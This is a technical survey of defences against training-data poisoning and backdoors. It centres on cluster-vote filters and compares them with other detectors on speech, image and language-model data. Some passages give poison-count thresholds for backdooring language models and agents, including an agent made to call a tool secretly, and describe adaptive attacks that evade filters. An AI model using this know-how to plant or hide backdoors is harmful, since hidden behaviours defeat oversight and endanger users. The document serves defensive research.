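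The number of poisoned examples needed to create a backdoor depends on the behaviour and the model. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on a four-billion-parameter model, in which the backdoor makes an AI agent secretly call an outside tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and this threshold held even when 750 examples made up 49% of the data. Working backdoors became common only from about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed and could not be predicted from the training loss. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), about 23 poisoned examples were enough for a reliable backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 15 or fewer were enough in a seven-billion-parameter model.

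*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial explanation using a very simple model, a single artificial neuron. As the poison rate $\pi$ falls, the trigger strength that the attacker needs grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the neuron can't learn new features, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if it can. When the poison becomes 10,000 times rarer, a neuron that can learn new features therefore needs a trigger 10 times stronger instead of 100. The required strength still depends on the share of poison, so this explains why dilution is a weak defence but not why the required number of poisoned examples stays nearly constant.

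Most of this evidence comes from language models, and none of it involves a cluster vote. Like the speech results, it suggests that the number of poisoned examples left after filtering is the main thing to measure, but no single count is safe for every attack.

### Survivors that build up over time

A model that passes one test can still acquire a backdoor if its owner keeps training it. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, call this *backdoor leakage*. They studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only the updates to a central server. A filter on the server removes most malicious updates in each round, but the effects of the few it misses accumulate in the model and can eventually give it the backdoor.

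In a test on handwritten characters with 3% malicious participants, the attack success rate approached 100% over 12,000 rounds for every existing defence compared, including SPECTRE.

Their remedy, shadow learning, trains a second model from scratch on filtered updates and stops early, before that model learns the backdoor. The main model still handles any input that it doesn't assign to the suspected target class. On the handwritten characters, shadow learning reduced attack success by 95–99% and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Stopping early without a filter worked when 3% of participants were malicious, because the model learned the main task before the backdoor, but it failed at 25% because the model learned the backdoor first.

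The result applies most directly to a defender who updates one model with each new batch of filtered data. Retraining from scratch prevents the weights from carrying a backdoor forward, but poisoned samples can still build up in the dataset. If five poisoned samples pass the filter each month and the defender keeps all accepted data, the dataset will contain 60 after a year. The defender should run the filter on the whole dataset before each retraining and repeat the backdoor test, even when each new batch looks harmless.

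### Which clean samples disappear

A filter can discard little of the clean data overall but much of the data from a small group, such as speakers with an unusual accent. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the clean data. If the filter discards 60% of that group's data and 4.4% of everything else, the overall loss of clean data is still only 5.5%.

Researchers have measured such losses with other filters. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports that EPIc, a poisoning defence that removes outliers, disproportionately removed legitimate samples from under-represented groups. Accuracy fell for the group on which the model was least accurate, and average accuracy understated this harm. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that, on skin images, one method kept almost all the clean samples of the largest class but discarded every clean sample of a smaller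 class early in training.

Another method looks for unusual samples and gives them more weight in training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) tested it on photographs of birds, in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. The method flagged about 70% of the birds in the less common setting, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. A filter that deleted the flagged photographs instead would shrink the two rare groups from 5.0% of the dataset to 1.6%.

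None of these studies tested a cluster vote. Thebaud and colleagues plotted the discarded recordings by class but didn't report losses by speaker, accent or recording quality. Their results hint that the vote discards unusually useful samples. Discarding about 5% of the unpoisoned data lowered accuracy by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.88 points lost when 30% of the poisoned dataset was deleted at random. The evidence is weak because both losses are close to the variation between repeated runs.

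Some of the "clean" data removed was mislabelled by accident, and losing it might improve the model. But flagged examples are often labelled correctly. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a human review of 40,000 scanned pages, which found a wrong or uncertain label on 11.8% of them. Each of eleven models then flagged every page where its predicted category differed from the label. Depending on the model, only 38–53% of the flagged pages had a wrong or uncertain label, and these made up 24–38% of all such pages.

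Even deleting likely errors may not help. In a dataset of 870,514 phone apps, three detectors all flagged the same 7,598 labels as suspicious. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports that deleting those apps made the classifier slightly worse, and deleting larger groups of flagged apps made it worse still. The test labels also contained errors, which could have hidden some of the benefit of deletion.

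A defender who knows which group each sample belongs to can filter more carefully. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes searching for abnormal samples within each group of each class, removing one suspicious set at a time, and testing a retrained model on clean validation data. This method requires group labels and clean data, and many defenders have neither.

### Alternatives to deletion

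Relabelling can do more than deletion, as the neighbour vote on SimCLR vectors showed. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) also relabels poisoned samples to help a model unlearn its backdoor, but it must first identify the source class. A cluster vote suggests the cluster's winning label as that class. Relabelling is risky when the vote has low precision. At the table's 0.1% poison rate, relabelling every sample the vote rejects would correct 99 poisoned samples but could corrupt as many as 5,495 clean ones. Relabelling makes more sense for a group of discards that a person has already confirmed as poison.

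*Down-weighting* keeps suspicious samples but reduces their influence on training. *Step-E* (2025) takes a similar approach to ordinary labelling errors, gradually increasing the share of samples it ignores during training. Even with a small weight, poisoned samples may still implant a backdoor. The speech filter caught 5,392 poisoned recordings. If influence is proportional to weight, keeping them all at a tenth of their normal weight would be like keeping about 540 at full weight.

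Training methods that tolerate wrong labels can also be unfair to small groups. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested such methods on a modified CIFAR-10 dataset. They protected the larger group's calibration (the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy) when fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong, but the smaller group's calibration suffered even at low error rates.

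Human review can recover clean samples and provide evidence of an attack. At ten seconds each, reviewing all 5,594 discards in the 0.1% case would take about 15.5 hours. Reviewing 300 of them chosen at random would take 50 minutes, with a 99.5% chance of including at least one poisoned sample. The reviewer would still have to recognise it, which is easy if it has a yellow sticker but impossible if the attack changed only the label. For rare samples, *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) recommends collecting several labels instead of dropping them.

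The defender can also keep the suspect images and remove only their labels, as the decoupling-based defence by Huang and colleagues does. This preserves the variety of the training images, but a model that has started to learn the backdoor may give triggered images the target label again.

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) takes the opposite approach, training on a small set of trustworthy samples chosen to cover the information in the clean data. A defender using a cluster vote could try keeping only samples from the purest clusters, but this would discard much more clean data, and clusters made up entirely of poison would still pass.

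Nobody has compared deletion, relabelling, down-weighting and more tolerant training after a cluster vote. Dey and Islam tested only deletion and suggested trying the other three next. Deletion is the safest default when precision is low, because it adds no false labels and removes all the poison that was caught.

### An acceptance procedure

Before using a filtered dataset, a defender can run five checks:

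1. Filter the data with settings chosen in advance, and keep a list of every discarded sample with its label and its cluster's winning label.
2. Count the removals by class and by any known subgroup. Review a random sample of the discards, and look more closely at any group that has lost far more than the others.
3. Retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data with several random seeds. Measure clean accuracy for each class and subgroup as well as overall.
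4. Delete the same number of samples from each class at random, retrain, and compare the two models. If the filtered model is clearly less accurate, the filter is discarding samples that matter more than average.
5. Plant a known backdoor in a copy of the dataset and repeat the whole process. If the encoder learns from the suspect data, add the poison before training the encoder. Measure how many planted samples survive and how often the trigger works, and compare that rate with the rate for a model trained without the planted samples. Then repeat the test with random deletion.

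The planted attack should vary in trigger strength, number of samples and choice of classes, since the speech filter stopped a quiet clap but missed a loud one. Even if none of 400 triggered inputs fools the model, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at 95% confidence, and with fewer inputs that upper limit would be higher. The limit applies only to the planted trigger, and a real attacker may have chosen one that the filter handles less well.

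## Attacks and datasets on which the vote fails

A cluster vote discards a poisoned sample only if most of the samples in its cluster have a different label. Some attacks evade the vote by moving poisoned samples away from their true class, and others by using labels that match the surrounding ones. Some datasets have no class labels to count. Few of the studies below tested a cluster vote, so most of the conclusions about it here are inferred from their results.

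### Poison that forms its own clusters

The speech filter missed almost all the poison when the clap was loud. Thebaud and colleagues report this without explaining it, but the loud clap probably made the poisoned recordings form their own clusters.

The amount of clean data lost supports this inference. If recordings with the loud clap had won the vote in clusters they shared with clean source-class recordings, the filter would have discarded those clean recordings and lost more clean data than usual. It discarded 5.83%, exactly the same share as when the clap was at 2% volume, an attack it filtered almost perfectly. The recordings with the loud clap therefore seem to have shared few clusters with clean recordings of their source class. They could have landed among genuine recordings of "left", perhaps because the second round of clustering uses the labels, though it is not obvious how adding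 a clap would make 25 different words resemble "left".

Sabolić and colleagues call an attack *disruptive* if it moves the poisoned samples away from all the clean ones in a self-supervised representation. They observed this with a strong patch trigger on ImageNet and with a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 that heavily distorts the images. With enough clusters, k-means would probably group these poisoned samples mainly with each other.

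Their defence, GSSD, has a test for this case. For each vector $z$ with label $y$, it finds the highest density that any other class gives to it:

$$v_y(z) = \max_{c \neq y} p_c(z).$$

A clean photograph of a dog usually looks a little like a cat or a horse, so it has a moderate density under at least one other class. A disruptively poisoned photograph looks like no other class, so its value is close to zero. The values in a poisoned class therefore form two peaks. GSSD finds the low point between the peaks and treats the class as poisoned if enough samples lie below it. It reduced the attack success rate from 99.33% to 0.06% for the clean-label attack and from 99.98% to 0.00% for the ImageNet patch attack.

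A defender could apply the same idea after a cluster vote by inspecting clusters that lie unusually far from every cluster with a different winning label. Nobody has tested this, and it could falsely flag naturally isolated classes, such as silence in the speech dataset. Another option is to use filters that split each class internally. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that activation clustering and spectral signatures keep some effectiveness against louder triggers, but they publish no figures.

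### Attacks on the network that computes the vectors

An attacker can also make a self-supervised network respond to a trigger. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* describes an attack on models that learn image representations and clusters at the same time. The attacker adds triggers to a small share of the unlabelled training images and does not control the labels or the training procedure.

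The attack exploits how such networks match altered copies of an image. If the trigger survives the alterations, it appears in both copies, and the network learns it as a stable feature of the image. The representations of images that share the trigger then move towards the same region, and the clustering part of training reinforces this. The trained model groups clean images normally but puts triggered ones in the wrong clusters. The attack worked on three image datasets, though its strength varied between them.

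The speech procedure runs k-means only after training the network, so the part of the attack that acts on cluster training doesn't apply. The first part applies to any method that matches altered copies, including DINO and SimCLR. This part also makes tests on clean data less informative for a defender, because an encoder that groups clean samples perfectly may still misplace every sample with the trigger.

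The same work tests a repair that trains a second model to copy the first one's behaviour on a small set of clean, unlabelled images. This restored much of the clustering ability but did not completely remove the trigger's influence.

Using a frozen encoder avoids training on the suspect data, but the encoder's own training data may also come from the web. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how DINOv2's developers selected 142 million training images from about 1.2 billion web images by their similarity to curated collections. To exploit this, an attacker would have to plant images before the encoder is trained and then use the same trigger against the defender's dataset, which is harder than poisoning the dataset alone. A defender could compute vectors with two encoders trained on different data and examine samples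 whose assigned class differs between them, though this too is untested.

### Poison with a correct label

The vote can't detect a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned samples keep their correct labels. A speed-limit sign with a sticker, for example, normally stays in a cluster of speed-limit signs, where its label matches the majority. Using more clusters or a stricter voting rule doesn't help, because the poisoned samples have the same label as their clean neighbours.

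Li and colleagues tested such an attack on a system that identifies the action, object and location in a spoken command. They wanted a short car horn to make the system mistake "activate" for "deactivate", so they altered genuine "deactivate" recordings and left the labels unchanged. In their abstract, they report a 99.8% success rate with 10% of the training data poisoned. But their experiments define the percentage over eligible recordings, which for this attack are those in the target class, so the poison would be less than 10% of the whole dataset.

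The clean-label attack needed more poison than a dirty-label one. With 1% of eligible recordings chosen at random and poisoned, the dirty-label attack succeeded 81.7% of the time and the clean-label attack only 1.8%. Choosing recordings that a model already found hard to tell apart from "activate" made the clean-label attack much stronger but unstable. With 1.5% poisoned, its best run succeeded 99.3% of the time, while ten runs with different random seeds averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 points.

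That choice might let a cluster vote remove some of the poison. Recordings near the border between two classes are more likely to fall in a cluster where the other class has the majority, so the vote may discard them whether or not they are poisoned. This would help only if the recordings that were hard for the attacker's model are also hard for the defender's encoder.

Li and colleagues tried two defences that look for the faint noise the attack adds to each recording. One is a detector that removes suspicious recordings, and the other is a denoiser that cleans every recording before training. The table gives the attack success rate for the version with chosen recordings:

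| Eligible recordings poisoned | No defence | Noise detector | Denoiser | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 1.1% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 99.7% | 23.7% | 87.3% | 5.0% |

At 10%, the detector stopped the attack even though its area under the curve was only 0.678. The attack probably failed because it needs many poisoned recordings, and even an imperfect filter can remove enough of them to stop it. Li and colleagues tested only an attacker unaware of the defences. They had trained both defences on other speech datasets, and training on this one might improve them.

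Filters that look for a subgroup within each class, such as SPECTRE, are also better suited to this problem than a cluster vote.

Clean-label attacks on text can use a writing style as the trigger. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) proposes a defence called REACT, which adds training examples in the suspicious style with labels other than the attacker's target, so that the style no longer predicts the target label. The defender has to identify the style first, and a cluster vote would not help find it because the labels look correct.

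Feature-collision attacks also leave the labels correct, but a vote can catch them. The neighbour vote caught the altered frog pictures, whose vectors lay among those of airplanes.

The vote catches the altered pictures only if the defender's encoder also places them among the airplanes. If only the victim model places them there, a different encoder may group them with the frogs, where their labels match and the vote would keep them. A defender who expects this attack therefore has a reason to also check vectors from a network similar to the victim model, preferably one trained on clean data.

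### Classes that overlap

A false label can also agree with its surroundings because two classes look alike. Dey and Islam measure how often this could happen with the *stealthy-flip pool*. For a source class $a$ and a target class $b$, it counts the source-class samples for which at least half of the nearest neighbours already have the target label:

$$\text{pool}(a \to b) = \#\Big\{\, i \in a : \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j = b] \geq \frac{1}{2} \,\Big\}.$$

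An attacker could give any of these samples the target label, and no more than half of its neighbours would have a different label. Computing this pool of samples requires an encoder and correct labels, but doesn't require running an attack or training a classifier.

The bleached stop sign in the ten-photograph example is the equivalent for a cluster vote. It lies in the speed-limit cluster, so the vote discards it under its correct label but would keep it if an attacker relabelled it "speed limit". The pool for a cluster vote therefore consists of the correctly labelled source-class samples that the vote, run on clean data, discards from clusters where the target class is the majority. The speech filter discarded about 4,660 recordings from the unpoisoned dataset, and most of them could probably pass if relabelled with their cluster's majority label. How many would suit a particular attack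 depends on their true class and their cluster's majority label.

Dey and Islam computed the pool for all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, then ran FLIP on four of them. They filtered the data with trimmed class averages and retrained the classifier three times for each pair:

| Source and target | Pool | Average precision | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
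| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

Detection got worse as the pool grew, but the final attack success rates of the three pairs with a non-zero pool were within 0.3 points of each other, even though the largest pool was almost four times the smallest. The size of the pool can therefore show whether a pair has any stealthy samples, but not how much of the attack will survive.

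Even that separation rests on one pair, because Dey and Islam trained classifiers for only one of the 29 pairs, out of 90, that have a pool of zero. The experiment also combines two methods, since the pool describes a neighbour check but the filter used class averages.

A second test gives some support for the zero-pool result. Dey and Islam required the attacker to choose only labels that kept the neighbour-disagreement score below a limit. On truck-to-deer, attack success without a filter fell from 99.9% to 1.7% with a limit of 0.9 and to 0.2% with a limit of 0.5. On dog-to-cat it fell gradually, because the attacker still had dog images whose encoder representations were similar to those of cats.

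An attacker may be able to mislabel more samples undetected than the pool contains. If many similar samples are given the same false label, they become neighbours that agree with each other, and further false labels look normal. Dey and Islam therefore treat the pool's size as a lower bound.

A defender who has a trusted older version of the dataset can compute the pool before collecting new labels. For class pairs with a large pool, a better encoder may separate the classes more clearly. If it doesn't, the defender may need labels from a second, independent source, since relabelled dogs that look like cats are hard to find among thousands of genuine cats.

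### Attackers who know the filter

Most of the tests so far used attacks that didn't take the defence into account. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed attacks against filters that look for poisoned examples as a separate group in a classifier's representations.

Some attacks keep the correct labels on a portion of the triggered training images. A classifier that relied on the trigger alone would get those images wrong, so it also has to use their ordinary content. The triggers are weaker and more varied in training than at test time, which keeps the backdoor effective and makes the poisoned images less alike. As a result, the classifier's vectors for poisoned images mix with those for clean images of the target class.

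The table shows the share of 150 falsely labelled CIFAR-10 images that four filters removed:

| Filter | Ordinary patch | Adapted patch | Ordinary blended picture | Adapted blended picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 10.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0% | 96.4% | 6.9% |

After filtering, the adapted patch attack still succeeded at least 93.1% of the time and the adapted blended attack at least 62.0%. The average silhouette score of the poisoned and clean groups was about 0.1 for the adapted attacks and between 0.26 and 0.47 for six ordinary attacks.

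This concealment also weakens the attack. When Qi and colleagues increased the number of correctly labelled triggered images in the blended attack from 0 to 450, SPECTRE's detection rate fell from 67.3% to zero, but the attack's success rate without a defence also fell, from 89.0% to 56.5%. The attacks also became easier to detect with about 1,000 falsely labelled images, because the classifier then learned a strong response to the trigger despite the correctly labelled images.

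A cluster vote on vectors learned without labels doesn't rely on the separation that these attacks suppress. Sabolić and colleagues tested GSSD against both attacks with 1% of the data poisoned, and reported attack success rates of 0.23% for the patch and 0.22% for the blended picture. They found that the poisoned samples still lay among samples of their original classes in the SimCLR representation, a condition that a cluster vote depends on.

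This is good evidence that GSSD resists those two attacks, but Qi and colleagues designed them to evade a different kind of filter. Sabolić and colleagues also report that GSSD withstood an adaptive attack of their own. Learning the vectors without labels is not enough to guarantee protection, because the blended attack defeated the decoupling-based defence, which also starts with SimCLR.

If a trigger did pull these samples into their own cluster, the target label could still be the most common one there, because the correctly labelled samples come from many classes and their votes would be divided. The target label might not have an absolute majority, though, so the stricter voting rule could help in this case.

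Dey and Islam gave their attacker more knowledge, including the defender's encoder and scoring code. The attacker chose which labels to change so that their suspicion scores stayed low. When the attacker targeted the class-average check on dog-to-cat, that check caught only 1.4% of the false labels, although it had been the best at ranking labels changed by ordinary FLIP. The neighbour check caught 58.5% of the same false labels.

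Under the same suspicion limit, the attacker could place 579 false labels that passed the class-average check but only 5 that passed the neighbour check. The neighbour check is harder to evade because its score is coarse. The distance to a class average changes continuously, so the attacker can find many samples just below the limit.

The advantage was much smaller in the retrained models. Against labels chosen to evade class averages, attack success differed by about two percentage points between the two checks. When the attacker targeted the neighbour check instead, switching to class averages slightly raised attack success, from 13.8% to 15.8%. Choosing a check that the attacker hasn't targeted is therefore not a reliable solution.

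Staying hidden also weakened the attack. Without a filter, the attack adapted to class averages succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for ordinary FLIP. After filtering, both succeeded about 24% of the time, so the attacker gained little from adapting on this pair. A stronger attacker might do better, because Dey and Islam's attacker could choose which labels to change but did not redesign the attack around the filter.

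Because the vote keeps only one label per cluster, it might be hard to evade one sample at a time. But an attacker who can reproduce the clusters knows which labels will pass, and can add poisoned samples to a cluster until their label is the majority. Keeping the encoder, the number of clusters and the random starting centres private would make this harder. A defender could also combine several clusterings, but no published test shows how well either measure works against an informed attacker.

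### Data without class labels

The vote works only if labels repeat within a cluster. In data for training a language model to answer questions, each prompt comes with a free-text answer, and most answers occur only once. The answers in a cluster would then usually tie, leaving no majority label to keep.

One replacement for the vote is CUBE, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2022. It clusters all the training texts in a model's representation space and removes outlying groups as poison. This can work when the trigger gives the poisoned texts something in common, but it doesn't test whether an answer fits its prompt.

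GraCeFul, the method in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), clusters gradients instead of representations. A sample's gradient describes how training on that sample would change the model's weights. It depends on both the prompt and the answer, so it can reflect an unusual relation between them even without a class label. GraCeFul converts each gradient into frequencies before clustering, then treats one of the resulting clusters as poisoned.

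On the question-answering dataset WebQA, GraCeFul formed tighter clean clusters than CUBE, which mislabelled many clean samples. On another such dataset, FreebaseQA, hierarchical clustering, k-means and spectral clustering all reduced measured attack success to zero and gave similar accuracy on clean questions. The features seem to matter more than the clustering algorithm, as Dey and Islam also found for checks that compare labels.

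*GradSentry* (2026) calls GraCeFul the best existing filter and proposes a different gradient measure, spectral entropy, which describes how evenly a gradient's strength is spread over its components. Its experiments use the language model Llama-2-7B and by default poison 10% of the samples. Souly and colleagues backdoored models with a far smaller share, 250 documents in much larger training sets, so a good result at 10% may not carry over to rare poison.

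Attack success is also harder to measure for generated text. *GradSentry* counts exact matches with the expected output and treats the result as a lower bound. A model that paraphrases the attacker's answer would count as safe, so a rate of zero doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

A defender could also create labels for the vote, for example by using a classifier to mark each answer to a harmful request as a refusal or an attempt to help. If poisoned samples teach the model to help when a trigger appears, their labels would differ from those of similar requests. This could work only for behaviours the defender thought to label, and nobody appears to have tested it with a cluster vote.

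For image-text pairs, the caption can take the place of a label. Gupta and Passerone describe how LAION keeps a pair in its datasets only if the CLIP vectors of the image and caption are similar enough. LAION uses this filter to improve data quality, but it should also remove some poison with false captions. It would miss a triggered image with an accurate caption, just as a cluster vote misses most clean-label poison.

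Gupta and Passerone propose a detector trained on known attacks. They compute vectors with ImageBind, a frozen encoder, and train simple classifiers to separate poisoned images from clean ones. They tested 20 versions on 176,200 images and three attacks, and a support vector machine performed best. The detector needs poisoned examples but no class labels, and an unfamiliar attack may require another detector.

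PatchSearch, the method in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, needs neither class labels nor trusted data. It searches the clusters for suspicious patches, then trains a classifier to find other images that contain the trigger, because the search scores alone do not always identify the poison precisely. On a clean dataset, PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images, or 5%, with only a small loss of accuracy. The speech filter removed a similar share of clean recordings, 5.45%. However, PatchSearch relies on the trigger being a patch smaller than the main object, so it may miss a faint pattern across the whole image.
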